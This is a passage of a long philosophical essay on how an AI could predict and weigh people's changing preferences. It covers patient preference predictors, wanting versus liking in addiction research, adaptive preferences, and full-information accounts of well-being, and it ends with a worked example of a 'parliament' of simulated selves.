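*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made treatment decisions for a relative. Of these, 21 supported the idea of a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests, not what the patient would have chosen. Many thought relatives should decide how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictors would be biased against minorities. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more accurate for people with more education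 and higher incomes, which gives some support to the concern about bias.

Researchers can check a predictor by asking people who are still able to answer, but those people will usually be imagining an illness they have never had. A predictor that perfectly matched what a healthy person would say about dialysis would also reproduce the mistaken pessimism of the healthy people in the dialysis study. Predicting the person's present preference in this way is enough if substituted judgement means following what the patient would have said before becoming ill. If it means following what they would decide now, after months of illness, the predictor also needs evidence from people who have lived with the condition.

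### Simulations that might have feelings

All these methods work by relating facts about a person to reactions that people have already had. A sufficiently powerful AI might instead simulate the person's brain in detail, give the simulation the experience and see how it reacts. This would not depend on precedent, so it could work even for experiences unlike any that people have had, such as having a new sense.

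People seem to want this sort of information. In *Evaluating Transformative Decisions*, Chituc, Paul and Crockett (2021) asked 100 childless adults to imagine a machine that would let them spend 24 hours in a possible future as the parent of their own child and return with vivid memories of it. Seventy-six per cent said they would go, and nearly all of those said they would pay, with a median price of $150.

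The same people had rated what parenthood would feel like as less important to the decision than the cost or discussing it with their partner. Chituc and colleagues think that people give little weight to what they find hard to evaluate, as when a shopper who can't judge a diamond's clarity goes by its size. If so, a digital twin built from people's stated reasons would underweight what parenthood would feel like, and a detailed simulation would correct this by including that feeling.

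A simulation that includes a person's feelings may itself feel them. Whether a computer program can be conscious is disputed, but if any program can, a working copy of a human brain is a strong candidate. If such a copy were conscious, an AI that used it to simulate someone's reaction to chronic pain would have created someone in chronic pain. Even comparing five careers for one client, by simulating ten years of each 20 times to allow for good and bad luck, would produce 1,000 years of experience.

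crazy88 and the co-author mention that accurate simulation might create beings with moral claims, but leave the question aside. Yudkowsky, commenting on their essay, says that the AI's model of the lives a person might lead "had better be abstract", because otherwise it could create people while it was still deciding whether to create them. Another reader quoted Iain Banks's novel *The Hydrogen Sonata*, in which advanced civilisations face the same problem. The more scrupulous ones either avoid simulating people in that much detail or plan to leave the simulation running indefinitely, since switching it off would kill everyone in it. Leaving it running would not make up for the pain, however, and it seems an extravagant way to choose a career.

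Asking the person's permission does not solve the problem either. The copy starts out with the same wishes as the original, so if the original agrees, the copy presumably does too at first. But the copy might change its mind after a week of pain, while the original waits comfortably for the result. People who have refused an experience are also less likely to agree to a simulation of it. In the study by Chituc and colleagues, only 47 per cent of those who were certain they did not want children would have taken the one-day preview. An AI would be simulating these people to learn whether having children would change their minds, and a full simulation would put copies of them through years of parenthood when most of them would not accept a day of it.

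An abstract model avoids this by representing the experience without having it, as a doctor can understand kidney stones without having had them. Yudkowsky admits he does not know how to build the whole system this way. The system must also value conscious experiences, not just predict them, and he has no good idea how it could do so without being conscious itself. He compares the general difficulty to modelling "things getting wet without modeling any water".

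It is easier to see how a designer could leave out the feeling when the goal is to predict a person's reaction than when it is to value the experience. For kidney stones, the model could keep the effects of the pain, recording that the person would cry out, ask for relief and refuse to go through it again. This works because doctors have seen how thousands of patients react. No one knows the effects of an experience that nobody has had, and the purpose of a detailed simulation was to find them out.

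The example of the new kind of food suggests how much accuracy an abstract model might lose. A model based only on the person's record gives a 4 in 7 chance that they will like the food, so trying it is worth the same as a sure 6. A perfect simulation would show whether they would like it, so they could eat the new food when they would value it at 9 and take the 6 otherwise, for an average of 4/7 × 9 + 3/7 × 6 = 7.7. The extra detail is therefore worth 1.7 points to the person, but three times in seven a simulated copy of them eats something it dislikes.

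Creating a copy of a person might be acceptable for predicting whether they would like a dessert, although tasting a real spoonful would provide the same information without creating anyone. An abstract model is good enough for a shark attack, which would be bad for the person on any plausible estimate. A detailed simulation is most useful when an experience could be very good or very bad for the person and they cannot try it first. Parenthood is such a case, because a day's preview would leave out most of what matters about it. The copy would have to raise the child for years, and by the end it might no longer want what the person wanted at the start.

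## Telling what a person has learned from how they have been changed

An AI may correctly predict that someone would want a thing after trying it, but the experience can change what they want either by teaching them something or by damaging them. Yudkowsky's heroin example is a clear case of damage. An accurate model of him as an addict would predict that he would be desperate for more, but he does not want that prediction to count as a reason to give him the drug.

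Yudkowsky worries about an AI with "direct empathy" for a person's future selves. It would treat each of their urges as a reason as strong as the urge itself, so it would have more reason to cause a severe drug addiction than a mild one. He proposes that the person's present values should judge the future experience instead. The AI would still predict how badly the person would crave heroin once addicted, but it would treat the craving as a fact about life on heroin, and the person's present values count that fact against such a life. The person can still care about their future self, as a mother can care about a toddler without agreeing to give him sweets for dinner.

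This remedy may ignore real discoveries. Suppose a man has never heard music and doesn't care about it. If an AI uses his present values to score a concert, it will count the company and the ticket price but give the music no value. The AI would also take into account any general wish he has to find new things to love, but that wish would count in favour of heroin too, since an addict has found something new to want. The man can add that he doesn't want any addictions, as nearly everyone would, but this protects him only from dangers he already recognises.

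### Wanting something without enjoying it

One way to separate heroin from music would be to check whether the later self enjoys the experience. It seems natural to assume that anyone who keeps going back to something enjoys it, and the scientists who first studied this in the brain assumed the same. James Olds was giving a rat brief electrical shocks through an electrode in its brain when he noticed that it kept returning to the place where it had received the last one (National Academy of Sciences, *Biographical Memoirs*, 1999). *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported the discovery. According to a Macmillan textbook, some of Olds's rats pressed a lever for these shocks for 24 hours without rest, as often as 5,000 times an hour. Rats will even choose the stimulation over food and water, as *Dopamine and Beyond* notes.

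Olds thought that the rats pressed the lever because the stimulation was pleasant. Later researchers concluded that the stimulation made the rats want more of it without necessarily giving them pleasure. *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* traces this change of view.

Researchers watch a rat's face to find out what it enjoys, as opposed to what it will work for. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* how this test changed their minds about dopamine, a chemical messenger that most scientists then believed produced pleasure. A toxin destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas of some rats. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord, but they licked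 their lips as usual when an experimenter put sugar solution in their mouths. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats pursue food harder without any sign that they liked it more.

People show the same separation. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, rate chocolate and vanilla milkshakes as highly as healthy people do, even when they are apathetic about getting one. In another study that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for cocaine or another for salt water. The cocaine dose was too small to produce any pleasure or any measurable effect on the heart, and the users said both buttons were worthless, but they still pressed the cocaine button more often.

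Brain stimulation can still be pleasurable. In the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath stimulated the septal area in patients with schizophrenia, who, unlike rats, could tell him how it felt. They felt pleasure, according to *The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders*, though the treatment did little for their illness. Someone who keeps pursuing a thing may or may not be enjoying it, so an AI has to ask how much it can infer from the pursuit.

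When something causes craving, going back for more can be weak evidence that a person enjoys it. Suppose 90 per cent of people who enjoy a food go back for more, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. If an AI starts out thinking that a man is equally likely to enjoy the food or not, and he goes back, the AI should raise its estimate of the chance that he enjoys the food to 90 per cent. Now suppose a drug causes such a strong craving that 80 per cent of people who don't enjoy it go back, along with 90 per cent of those who do. If the AI again starts at 50 per cent and the man goes back for the drug, its estimate should rise only to 53 per cent.

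*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* also suggests that intense pleasures may be rarer than intense desires because the brain's circuit for liking is small and fragile, while the one for wanting is large and robust. An AI should therefore predict how much a person will enjoy something separately from how hard they will pursue it, for example by using ratings that people gave during the experience, as the dialysis patients did.

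Heroin can give its users pleasure. Most of the original evidence for Robinson and Berridge's theory comes from stimulants such as cocaine, and critics doubt that it applies to opioids. In one study the critics cite, 50 milligrams of heroin gave people addicted to it a euphoric high but had no detectable effect on their dopamine. Robinson and Berridge reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) that the participants had been on methadone, a substitute opioid, until the day before, which can mask the effect, and that brain scans detect only large changes in dopamine. They accept that no study has yet shown heroin itself raising dopamine in humans, though two studies found that other opioids do.

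Yudkowsky's example does not depend on how this dispute turns out. Even if every dose were delightful, the addict's desperation would be a poor guide to whether the delight was worth it. But the example is simplified, because according to Robinson and Berridge only 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. An AI predicting how a particular man would react therefore has to allow for two quite different later selves.

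### Preferences that shrink to fit hardship

Yudkowsky's remedy trusts present values over later ones, which is backwards for someone whose present values are the result of damage. *The Desire Machine*, a philosophy paper on changes of desire, describes adaptive preferences, which people form because they cannot satisfy their old desires, and cites Jon Elster's 1983 work as one discussion of them. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum made the related point that people's preferences adapt to what is available to them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) cite Sen and Nussbaum in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* when they ask how an AI should help people whose preferences have adapted to oppressive surroundings.

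Suppose a girl wants to become a nurse, but her family is poor and there is no school she can go to. By 30 she no longer wants to be a nurse, and she says she has everything she needs. An AI that went by her present values would leave her alone. Checking her beliefs for errors would not change that, because she knows what nurses do.

The dialysis patients adapted differently. Their feelings had adjusted, and they were in a good mood most of the time, but they still wanted to be healthy and thought they would be much happier if they had never been ill. An AI should treat a recovered mood as a good sign, but it should be more suspicious when the person has stopped wanting anything better.

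Still, giving up a desire because one cannot satisfy it is often sensible. A man of 40 who no longer wants to be a professional footballer is better off than one who still does. He can no longer become one, but someone could still offer the woman a place at a nursing college and support her family while she studied. An AI could predict what she would want a month after receiving a real offer. If she would want to go, her contentment depended on having no choice, and her present preference is weak evidence of whether she would benefit. If she would visit the college, talk to the students and still prefer her present life, the AI has a much better reason to believe her. The test can fail, because 15 years without hope might leave someone unable to want the place even if she would have flourished there.

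*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of adaptation, in which a machine performs minor brain surgery that makes a person desire everything that actually happens. They are never frustrated again, but they also lose any motive to change anything. The paper argues that nobody should enter the machine, and that this is a problem for the theory that a person's good consists in having satisfied desires. The argument for entering starts from the reasonable thought that someone who could acquire either a desire to go to Mars or a desire to take up woodworking would do better with the second, because it is easier to satisfy. But if easily satisfied desires are better, desires that are already satisfied are best, and those are the only kind the machine produces.

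Judging a change by the desires the person will have afterwards leads to this machine. Using their earlier desires instead has the opposite fault of counting ordinary changes of mind as bad, because people who stop wanting something usually stop trying to get it. For example, by the desires of a child who wants to be an astronaut, growing up to want something else would be a very bad outcome.

### Four rules for sorting changes

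An AI therefore needs a further rule for deciding whether a changed preference reflects an insight. The table applies four candidate rules to four people: a man who would love durian if he tasted it, a man who would crave heroin after using it, a woman who would love the child she had, and the woman who gave up wanting to be a nurse. A changed preference passes if the rule treats it as an insight.

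| Rule | Durian | Heroin | Parenthood | Resignation to poverty | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person would have agreed to the change beforehand | Passes | Fails, unless he was willing to risk addiction | Passes only if she already wanted to become a parent | Fails, if she once wanted more | Excludes discoveries that people would not have chosen to make |
| Both the earlier and the later self endorse it | Passes | Fails, if either self objects | Passes only if she wanted it and is glad | Fails, if she once wanted more | Gives the earlier self a veto, and the change may have produced the later self's approval |
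| The preference survives once craving or withdrawal has passed | Passes | Uncertain, because urges can last for years | Passes | Passes | Permanent damage passes |
| The change runs through noticing features of the experience | Passes | The pleasure passes and the craving fails | Unclear | Fails | Needs a standard for what counts as noticing |

Acquiring a taste for durian passes the first rule because most people don't mind coming to like a fruit, even if the smell puts them off eating it. The AI has to ask the man about the change in his tastes and not just about the first mouthful. The same question is much less useful for parenthood. A woman who doesn't want children will usually not want to become someone who puts a child before her work either, so asking her can only confirm her refusal. The rule also doesn't help with people who were born into poverty and never wanted more, because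 they have no earlier, more ambitious self for the AI to consult.

The second rule adds a check for people who agreed to a change and later regretted it. A man may try heroin because he is sure he can handle it, but Robinson and Berridge note that addicts often sincerely want to quit. A contented addict would pass this added check, but the rule would still exclude his change if his earlier self would have objected to it.

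Both rules allow the earlier self to overrule a later self who is happy. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* defends this, using a thought experiment by the philosopher Richard Arneson (2006). Arneson imagines that he is married to Sam, committed to his friends and family, and dedicated to philosophy and mountain biking. A pill would erase these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. Taking it would make him more satisfied over his lifetime, and afterwards he would not want to undo the change.

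The essay considers whether refusing the pill is like neglecting one's old age, which people do regret. It argues that the two differ because a person's older self will exist whatever he does when young, whereas nobody will ever have the desires the pill produces unless Arneson takes it. If he refuses, he neglects no wishes that he will ever have. This argument rests on the view that it is good to satisfy the preferences people have or will have anyway, but neither good nor bad to create new preferences in order to satisfy them.

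This seems right about the pill, but a mother's love for her daughter also depends on having had her, and a man's love of durian depends on having tasted it. A good reply about durian is that the man's sense of taste already disposes him to love the fruit, and the essay accepts that people can be misinformed about how they would feel. This reply only partly applies to parenthood. If the woman adores her nephews, some of the love she would feel for a daughter comes from a disposition she already has, but some would come from how having the daughter changed her.

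### Waiting for the craving to pass

People apply the third rule to themselves when they sleep on a purchase. It works for the food with the singular taste because the craving the food causes wears off after a month, and the person can then say whether they want more. Addiction is harder. An AI that waited only for withdrawal to end would stop too early, since Robinson and Berridge report that craving can be stronger after a month without a drug than in the first few days. The urge can persist for months or years in people who are not in withdrawal or distress and no longer expect to like the drug much. If the AI instead waited for the urge to disappear completely, it might have to wait for the rest of the person's life.

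The result also depends on where the AI asks. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over, presumably because they know they can't smoke on board. Someone who has finished a detoxification programme may likewise have little desire for heroin in the clinic but relapse at home. The AI should therefore predict what this person would want at home as well as in the clinic, and treat a large difference between the two as a sign of craving.

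Waiting does not help with changes that do not wear off. Parents normally keep loving their children, so their love passes the test whether or not it began as an insight. The resigned woman also passes because she has no craving to get over, and if anything she will become more settled the longer an AI waits.

### Noticing what an experience is like

The last rule concerns how the change came about. A man who tries durian notices that it is sweet and creamy, and wants more because of that. The cocaine users who pressed the button for a dose they could not feel had nothing to notice, so they cannot have preferred that button because of what the drug was like. A person who takes heroin may learn how good the euphoria feels, which he could not fully have known before, and may also acquire a craving. The rule allows the AI to use what he learned and discard the craving. Even if he knew exactly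 how good heroin felt, he could still decide that it wasn't worth the life that came with it.

An AI with a good enough model of the person could test for this by changing one thing at a time. For the food with the singular taste, it could simulate the person eating the dish without the ingredient that causes the craving. If they would still want a second helping, the taste is enough to explain the preference. The AI could then simulate them eating a bland version that still contains the ingredient. If they would still want more, the craving alone can produce the preference, so wanting more is poor evidence that they liked the taste.

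Trying to remove the effect of attachment works badly for parenthood. The AI would have to model the mother seeing her daughter as a friendly stranger would, and the stranger would notice a pleasant, rather noisy child. The mother's attachment directs her attention to things about her daughter that are really there, but it also makes them matter to her, so removing it removes most of what she says she has discovered.

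The rule also needs a standard for what counts as noticing, because someone who came out of the desire machine would say he had finally noticed how wonderful everything was. *The Desire Machine* proposes such a standard, which it calls fittingness. Fear fits things that could harm the person who feels it, belief fits what is true, and on this view desire fits things that are good. A satisfied desire benefits a person more the better it fits its object, so if the machine makes a man desire all the world's injustices, he gains little when that desire is satisfied. What is good may differ between individuals. For example, dog food is good for a dog to want but not for its owner to want.

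The proposal gives the intuitive answer about the machine, but it abandons the idea that a person's own desires determine what is good for them. An AI using it would need its own view of what is worth wanting before it could interpret anyone's change of mind. Shemmer's benevolent advisor has the same problem. The AI could avoid it in easy cases by checking whether the thing the person claims to have noticed is there, and whether other people with the same tastes notice it too. The man who finds his broken boiler splendid would fail the second check, because nobody else finds it splendid.

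### A chain of small improvements

Asking a person to agree in advance seems safer if the AI makes only small changes and asks again before each one. The commenter who wanted an AI to lead people to wireheading through a series of welcome improvements relied on this.

Suppose a woman cares about doing things for their own sake, apart from how they make her feel, and the strength of this concern is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. She would agree to any change that made her happier and lowered the number by no more than 5. After ten changes that each lower it by 5, the number is 0, and she no longer objects to spending her life attached to an electrode that gives her pleasure. She agreed sincerely each time, but she would have refused if the AI had asked her at the beginning about a drop of 50.

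Asking the original person whether they want the end result would block the machine, but it would also stop a five-year-old from growing up, because the adult will have lost interest in nearly everything the child cares about. *The Desire Machine* considers allowing a change if it makes a person's desires more coherent with one another. This seems to rule out the machine, since this standard favors modest changes that start from the desires a person already has. The paper objects that an adult's desires are hardly a more coherent version of a five-year-old's, that a person with no desires is perfectly coherent, and that Stalin's desire to send his enemies to Siberia fitted in well with his other desires. A wirehead whose only desire is to stay connected is also coherent, and the small steps show that modest changes can turn someone into one.

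The remaining option is to check each step separately, for instance with the rule about noticing. This requires very accurate checks. If an AI is right 95 per cent of the time when it judges that a step is an insight, and its mistakes are independent, a chain of 20 approved steps has only a 36 per cent chance (0.95²⁰) of containing no mistake. One bad step may spoil the rest, because the person it produces judges every later step.

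It also matters who chooses the steps. If a person would welcome either of two improvements at each of 20 steps, there are more than a million possible sequences. An AI that could predict the result of each sequence could first choose what the person would become, then find a series of welcome changes that produced it. Even the person's genuine agreement at every step would put little limit on what the AI could turn them into.

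### Changes that are not corrections

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some changes in preference are neither insight nor damage. If people's preferences changed only because they learned what they liked, an AI could treat their underlying likes as fixed and aim to satisfy them, even before people discovered what they were. It could also correct false beliefs, and perhaps predict what someone would want if they thought harder. That would be enough to handle the cases of Fred's diamond and the untried dessert.

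But people's preferences also drift, and some people change theirs on purpose, for example by practising an art to appreciate it better. A transformative experience may also change a person's preferences without their intending it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that when values genuinely change, the later preferences are in no sense more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Suppose a woman who loves travelling still ranks it first after an AI tells her everything it can about life with a child. If she had the child, she would rank staying at home first, and would remember exactly what travelling was like. Both rankings could be fully informed, so predicting the second does not show that the first is a mistake.

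The difference between learning and genuine change is not always sharp. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that discovering what we find pleasant can change what we value for its own sake. Someone may join a choir after learning that they enjoy singing, and ten years later care about the choir even on evenings when they would rather be at home. The shift from learning to change does not happen at any one rehearsal. An AI could still be confident that the first month was mostly learning and the tenth year was not.

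Arneson thought that some changes of this kind leave a person neither better nor worse off. He wrote that if a friend accidentally swallowed the pill in his example, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* objects that we would then have no reason, for the friend's sake, to stop someone from slipping the pill into his drink. That is hard to accept, especially if the friend would be horrified by the idea. An AI could agree with Arneson that neither life is better and still object to how the friend was changed.

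An AI could avoid choosing between the two sets of preferences by always serving the ones a person has now. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that this can also shift or manipulate people's preferences in undesirable ways. Preventing that would require deciding which changes of value are legitimate, and they do not think it is obvious how to do so. They suggest that the people an AI assistant affects negotiate and agree on a standard for what a good assistant does, and that the assistant be aligned with that standard instead of with the preferences of any one version of the person. Such standards can settle some cases without a theory of value change. For example, a doctor may not get a patient addicted to a drug, however grateful the patient would be for the next dose. It would be much harder to agree on what an assistant should tell a woman who does not want children when it predicts that she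 would love her child if she had one.

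## Comparing experiences that no single person could have

Suppose an AI correctly predicts that a woman who does not want children would love her child if she had one. That prediction alone isn't enough for her to decide whether to have one, because she might be just as glad of her life without children. The AI could simulate both lives and find that, at 50, the mother would not give up her daughter for anything and the childless woman would not give up her laboratory. But each woman knows only her own life from the inside, so to rank the lives, the AI needs a judge who knows both.

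Someone who has eaten pineapple can still taste durian much as they would have before, so it is easy to find a person who can judge both fruits. But living a whole life changes the person who would have to judge the next one. Suppose the AI simulates the woman living both lives in turn, with her memory intact, and she prefers whichever life she lives first. If she lives without children first, she rates that life 7, then rates parenthood 5 because she misses her freedom. If she becomes a mother first, she rates parenthood 7, then rates the childless life 4 because she misses her daughter.

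Sobel's ice cream tester deals with this problem by varying the order of the flavours. The AI could likewise simulate the two lives in both orders and average the ratings, which gives parenthood 6 and childlessness 5.5. But parenthood scores higher only because the woman missed her daughter more than she missed her freedom, and an actual childless woman would not miss a daughter she never had. The AI could instead use only the rating of whichever life came first. Both lives then get a 7, but each rating comes from a woman who has lived only that life, so the AI still has no judge who knows both.

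### Living each life and forgetting it

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the full-information approach is unworkable, fifteen years before using the ice cream test to defend informed preferences. crazy88 and the co-author set out four of his objections and ask whether they also threaten CEV. Two of the objections start from the claims that only someone who has experienced certain lives can evaluate those lives, and that experiencing one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.

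If both claims are true, Sobel thinks the most plausible way to inform the judge is an amnesia model. The idealized self lives one life, has its memory of that life erased, and lives the next as if it were the only one. After the last life, all the memories come back and the self compares the lives.

Amnesia stops the woman from missing her daughter while she lives without children, but once her memories return, each life can again affect how she sees the others. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life alongside many others may be very unlike living it. Suppose she spent one life in a convent, where the long silences meant a great deal to her, and another as a trial lawyer. When she remembers both, she might recall the silences perfectly but find them tedious, because she may no longer have the standards that made the convent life good for her. Former colostomy patients may have had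 a mild form of this problem, since they valued life with a colostomy much lower than current patients did.

Sobel also worries that the process could drive the idealized self mad. An idealized self who had lived 100 lives of 80 years each would suddenly remember 8,000 years. Requiring the idealized self to be sane may not help, as crazy88 and the co-author point out. Perhaps any self similar enough to the original person to speak for her would go mad, so nobody would meet the requirement.

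A judge who stayed sane might still conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. The essay compares this to how we might see our own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage. We might judge it by what we had lost and be unable to see how good it still was. A self that has known something close to perfection might see an ordinary life the same way. Sobel accepts that death can sometimes be good for a person, but he worries that the judge would recommend it because of the contrast with its own life.

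The last of the four objections, which Sobel calls "too many voices", is that the woman may evaluate the same facts differently at 25, 45 and 70, even if the AI fully informs her at each age. She might value adventure most at 25 and company most at 70. This objection does not depend on amnesia. Choosing one age seems arbitrary, and the claim that all three versions of her would agree needs an argument. Combining their views requires a rule for trading one off against another. The choice about children makes this harder, because there are two possible 70-year-olds, one who raised a daughter and one who did not, and the woman's decision determines which will exist.

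The more general complaint behind these objections is that the limits a full-information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value", in Sobel's words, which Murphy quotes. Having only one life is such a limit. Part of what a marriage or a vocation means to people is that they gave up others for it, which a judge who has tried them all has not done. Murphy compares the complaint to a criticism of John Rawls's thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing who they will be. Critics said these people were too abstract because they lacked the particular circumstances a person needs to decide anything.

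### A judge who can appreciate everything

Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that the idea of such a judge makes sense. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains why with another ice cream example. Choosing licorice over peach does not change anyone's tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of "resolute obtuseness", ignoring what they feel, is also choosing whether to develop or stifle certain sensibilities. A sympathetic person notices every awkward pause at dinner, so they cannot enjoy the obtuse person's untroubled evening. The obtuse person cannot see what the sympathetic one gets out of listening to a friend's worries for three hours.

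Fully appreciating either life therefore requires already being a certain sort of person. To fully appreciate both lives, a judge would have to change character so completely between them that it would have no character of its own on which to base a preference.

Norlin thinks Rosati has shown only that trying to imagine such a judge leads to awkward problems, not that such a judge is impossible. Memory might help the judge. An adult can remember why a toy mattered so much at the age of five without wanting it back, and a judge might similarly remember what was good about the convent without becoming a nun again. But remembering why the toy mattered does not determine how much it should count against something the adult wants now, and the judge has to make that kind of comparison for every pair of lives.

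Rosati also questions why the actual person should care about the judge's verdict, even if such a judge exists. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. The informed self must be able to empathise with the friends to understand how uncomfortable this makes them. If the actual person has no empathy, the wishes of an empathetic self may not matter to them. Someone who hates chocolate need not order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of them would like them to. Railton's version, based on what the informed self would want the actual self to want, has the same difficulty, since the advice still comes from someone with different concerns.

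This matters because full-information accounts were supposed to keep a person's good connected to what motivates them. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that this connection is appealing because it is unclear why a person should take an interest in something that has no link to their motivations. Loeb thinks it doesn't help to say that everyone desires their own good, whatever it turns out to be, because we can still ask why anyone should have that desire. He also raises more practical objections to full information. Learning enough could take lifetimes, and the verdict might change as more information came in. If the judge knew only the science of the person's own day, what was good for the person would implausibly depend on when they lived.

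Part of Rosati's case is that full-information accounts identify people with their current motivations, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motivations. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that we can count the ideals among the motivations. If the tactless person has always wanted to be a good friend, the empathetic self's advice appeals to something they care about, even though they feel no empathy when they speak. Someone without that ideal might still care that their friends are about to stop inviting them. An AI that gives advice can look for such a connection to what the person already cares about and point it out. As Norlin says, whether people would care what their informed selves want is an empirical question, which researchers could start to answer by asking them.

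Norlin also limits Rosati's arguments to a judge who knows everything about the options. Rosati might accept a theory that required only the knowledge a person is *capable* of having. The woman choosing whether to have a child would then need to learn only as much about parenthood as she can take in as she is. She might not learn enough to decide, but the theory wouldn't require imagining a person who had lived every life.

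### Judging lives without living them

The amnesia model assumes that the judge has to live each life. In a comment on crazy88's essay, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI instead turn the person's messy way of making decisions into a coherent set of values, and use these to evaluate abstract models of the lives the person might lead. Under this procedure, no one has to forget a life or cope with remembering it. Another reader complained that objections like the one about madness treat the judge as a human being. This seems right, because a program that scores descriptions of lives will not break down after scoring many of them unless its designers copy that human weakness into it.

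The worry about misjudging lives is harder to answer. Yudkowsky says the problem leads into "much thornier territory" if a judge must live both lives to compare them, but the order of living them affects the comparison. He suggests judging the lives by the person's present values, which removes the effect of order because the person lives neither life before the comparison. But the woman's present values may leave out what is good about motherhood, just as the values of the man who had never heard music left out the music. Yudkowsky admits that he has moved this objection into the problem of how to build the judge.

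Yudkowsky answers the "better off dead" objection more fully. He suspects that Sobel's imagined judge, like the former colostomy patients on Kahneman's account, is measuring a loss from its own position. People typically weigh losses about 2 to 2.5 times as heavily as equal gains. Suppose the judge's own life is worth 100, the ordinary person's is worth 20 and being dead is worth 0. Compared with the judge's own life, the ordinary life is a loss of 80. Doubling that loss gives −160, which makes the ordinary life seem much worse than being dead.

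The arithmetic is wrong, however, because the judge compares the ordinary life with its own life but doesn't do the same with death. Seen from 100, being dead is a loss of 100, which doubles to −200, so the ordinary life still comes out ahead. The ordinary person also never had the 100 and does not feel its absence. Yudkowsky points out that evaluating everything as a gain or a loss already gives people circular preferences in laboratory experiments. To have coherent values, an AI therefore has to replace these judgments with evaluations of the outcomes themselves, regardless of Sobel's objection. If the AI also gives the judge an accurate model of the person, the judge can see that the person's life is worth 20 to them and that improvements would feel like gains. Another reader added that a judge whose own life is so much better should recommend raising the person to the same level, since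 the AI can evidently do this.

A more general reply is that the AI only needs to estimate the value of each life, whereas a philosophical definition has to be exact. If the AI rates one life at 60 and another at 20, and is seldom off by more than 10 on either, it will seldom rank them in the wrong order.

This reply works less well for the choices people most want help with, where the two lives are close. The errors Sobel describes would also tend to go in the same direction. If recovering the memory of 100 lives makes the judge impatient with quiet ones, it will underrate the convent every time, and more simulations will not average out the error.

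One variant of Railton's theory makes the judge's task easier. The judge relives each life and reports only how satisfying it felt, not which life it would want. Because the satisfaction is a fact about the life, judges of any age or character should give the same report, which deals with the "too many voices" problem. The judge compares the lives in pairs and can repeat the comparisons as often as it likes. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins, one if the judge can't tell the two apart, and none if it loses. Suppose lives X and Y are too close to call, and so are Y and Z, but X is clearly more satisfying than Z. X then scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1, so the close calls do not prevent a consistent ranking.

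The answer to this question does not predict what the woman would prefer, though. The most satisfying life open to her might be that of a successful swindler who never feels guilty. She might accept that this life would feel wonderful and still be horrified at the thought of living it.

### A parliament of simulated selves

crazy88 and the co-author suggest doing without a single judge. Their model takes its inspiration from an idea of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates many versions of the person, starting from different ages and following different paths through life. It appoints some of them to a parliament, where they vote on what the person should do and make trades with one another.

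They say this avoids three of Sobel's four objections. Voting and trading combine the views of selves at different times, which deals with "too many voices". No member undergoes amnesia, so none has to reinterpret a forgotten life or risk being driven mad by remembering it. The "better off dead" objection probably still applies, because members who have had extraordinary lives could still look down on the ordinary person. Yudkowsky called the parliament the best model offered so far for combining the selves. He said that CEV had always needed to consider a range of possible selves, and that an AI could have as many voices as its hardware could model.

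Trading is the most attractive part. Suppose one member cares a great deal about not having children and slightly about staying in the country, while another cares a great deal about moving abroad and slightly about having children. They can agree that the person will move abroad and have no children, so each gets what matters more to it. Nobody has to work out whether the first member's feelings about children are stronger than the second's feelings about moving.

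If the only question is whether to have a child, the two members have nothing to trade and the vote is tied. The obvious way to break the tie is to ask how much each of them cares. Suppose they rate the two lives and the AI adds up the ratings:

| | Childlessness | Parenthood |
|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Self 2 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 12 | 13 |
| Total with self 1's ratings doubled | 20 | 19 |

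Parenthood wins 13 to 12. If the AI doubles self 1's ratings, childlessness wins 20 to 19, although neither self's preferences have changed.

The AI cannot find out which scale is right by watching what self 1 does, because both scales predict the same choices, including choices between gambles. Suppose self 1 rates life in a commune at 0. It is then indifferent between parenthood for certain and a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of childlessness and a 25 per cent chance of the commune, because 0.75 × 8 = 6. With the doubled ratings, parenthood is worth 12 and the gamble 0.75 × 16 = 12, so self 1 is still indifferent. Simulating self 1 in more detail would predict its choices more accurately, but those choices would still fit both scales equally well.

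More generally, let w be the number by which the AI multiplies self 1's ratings before adding them to self 2's. Childlessness wins when

8w + 4 > 6w + 7

which is true whenever w is greater than 1.5. The AI does not always need to know w. If self 2 also preferred childlessness, childlessness would win for any positive w. The scale matters only when the members disagree, but disagreement is the reason for having a parliament.

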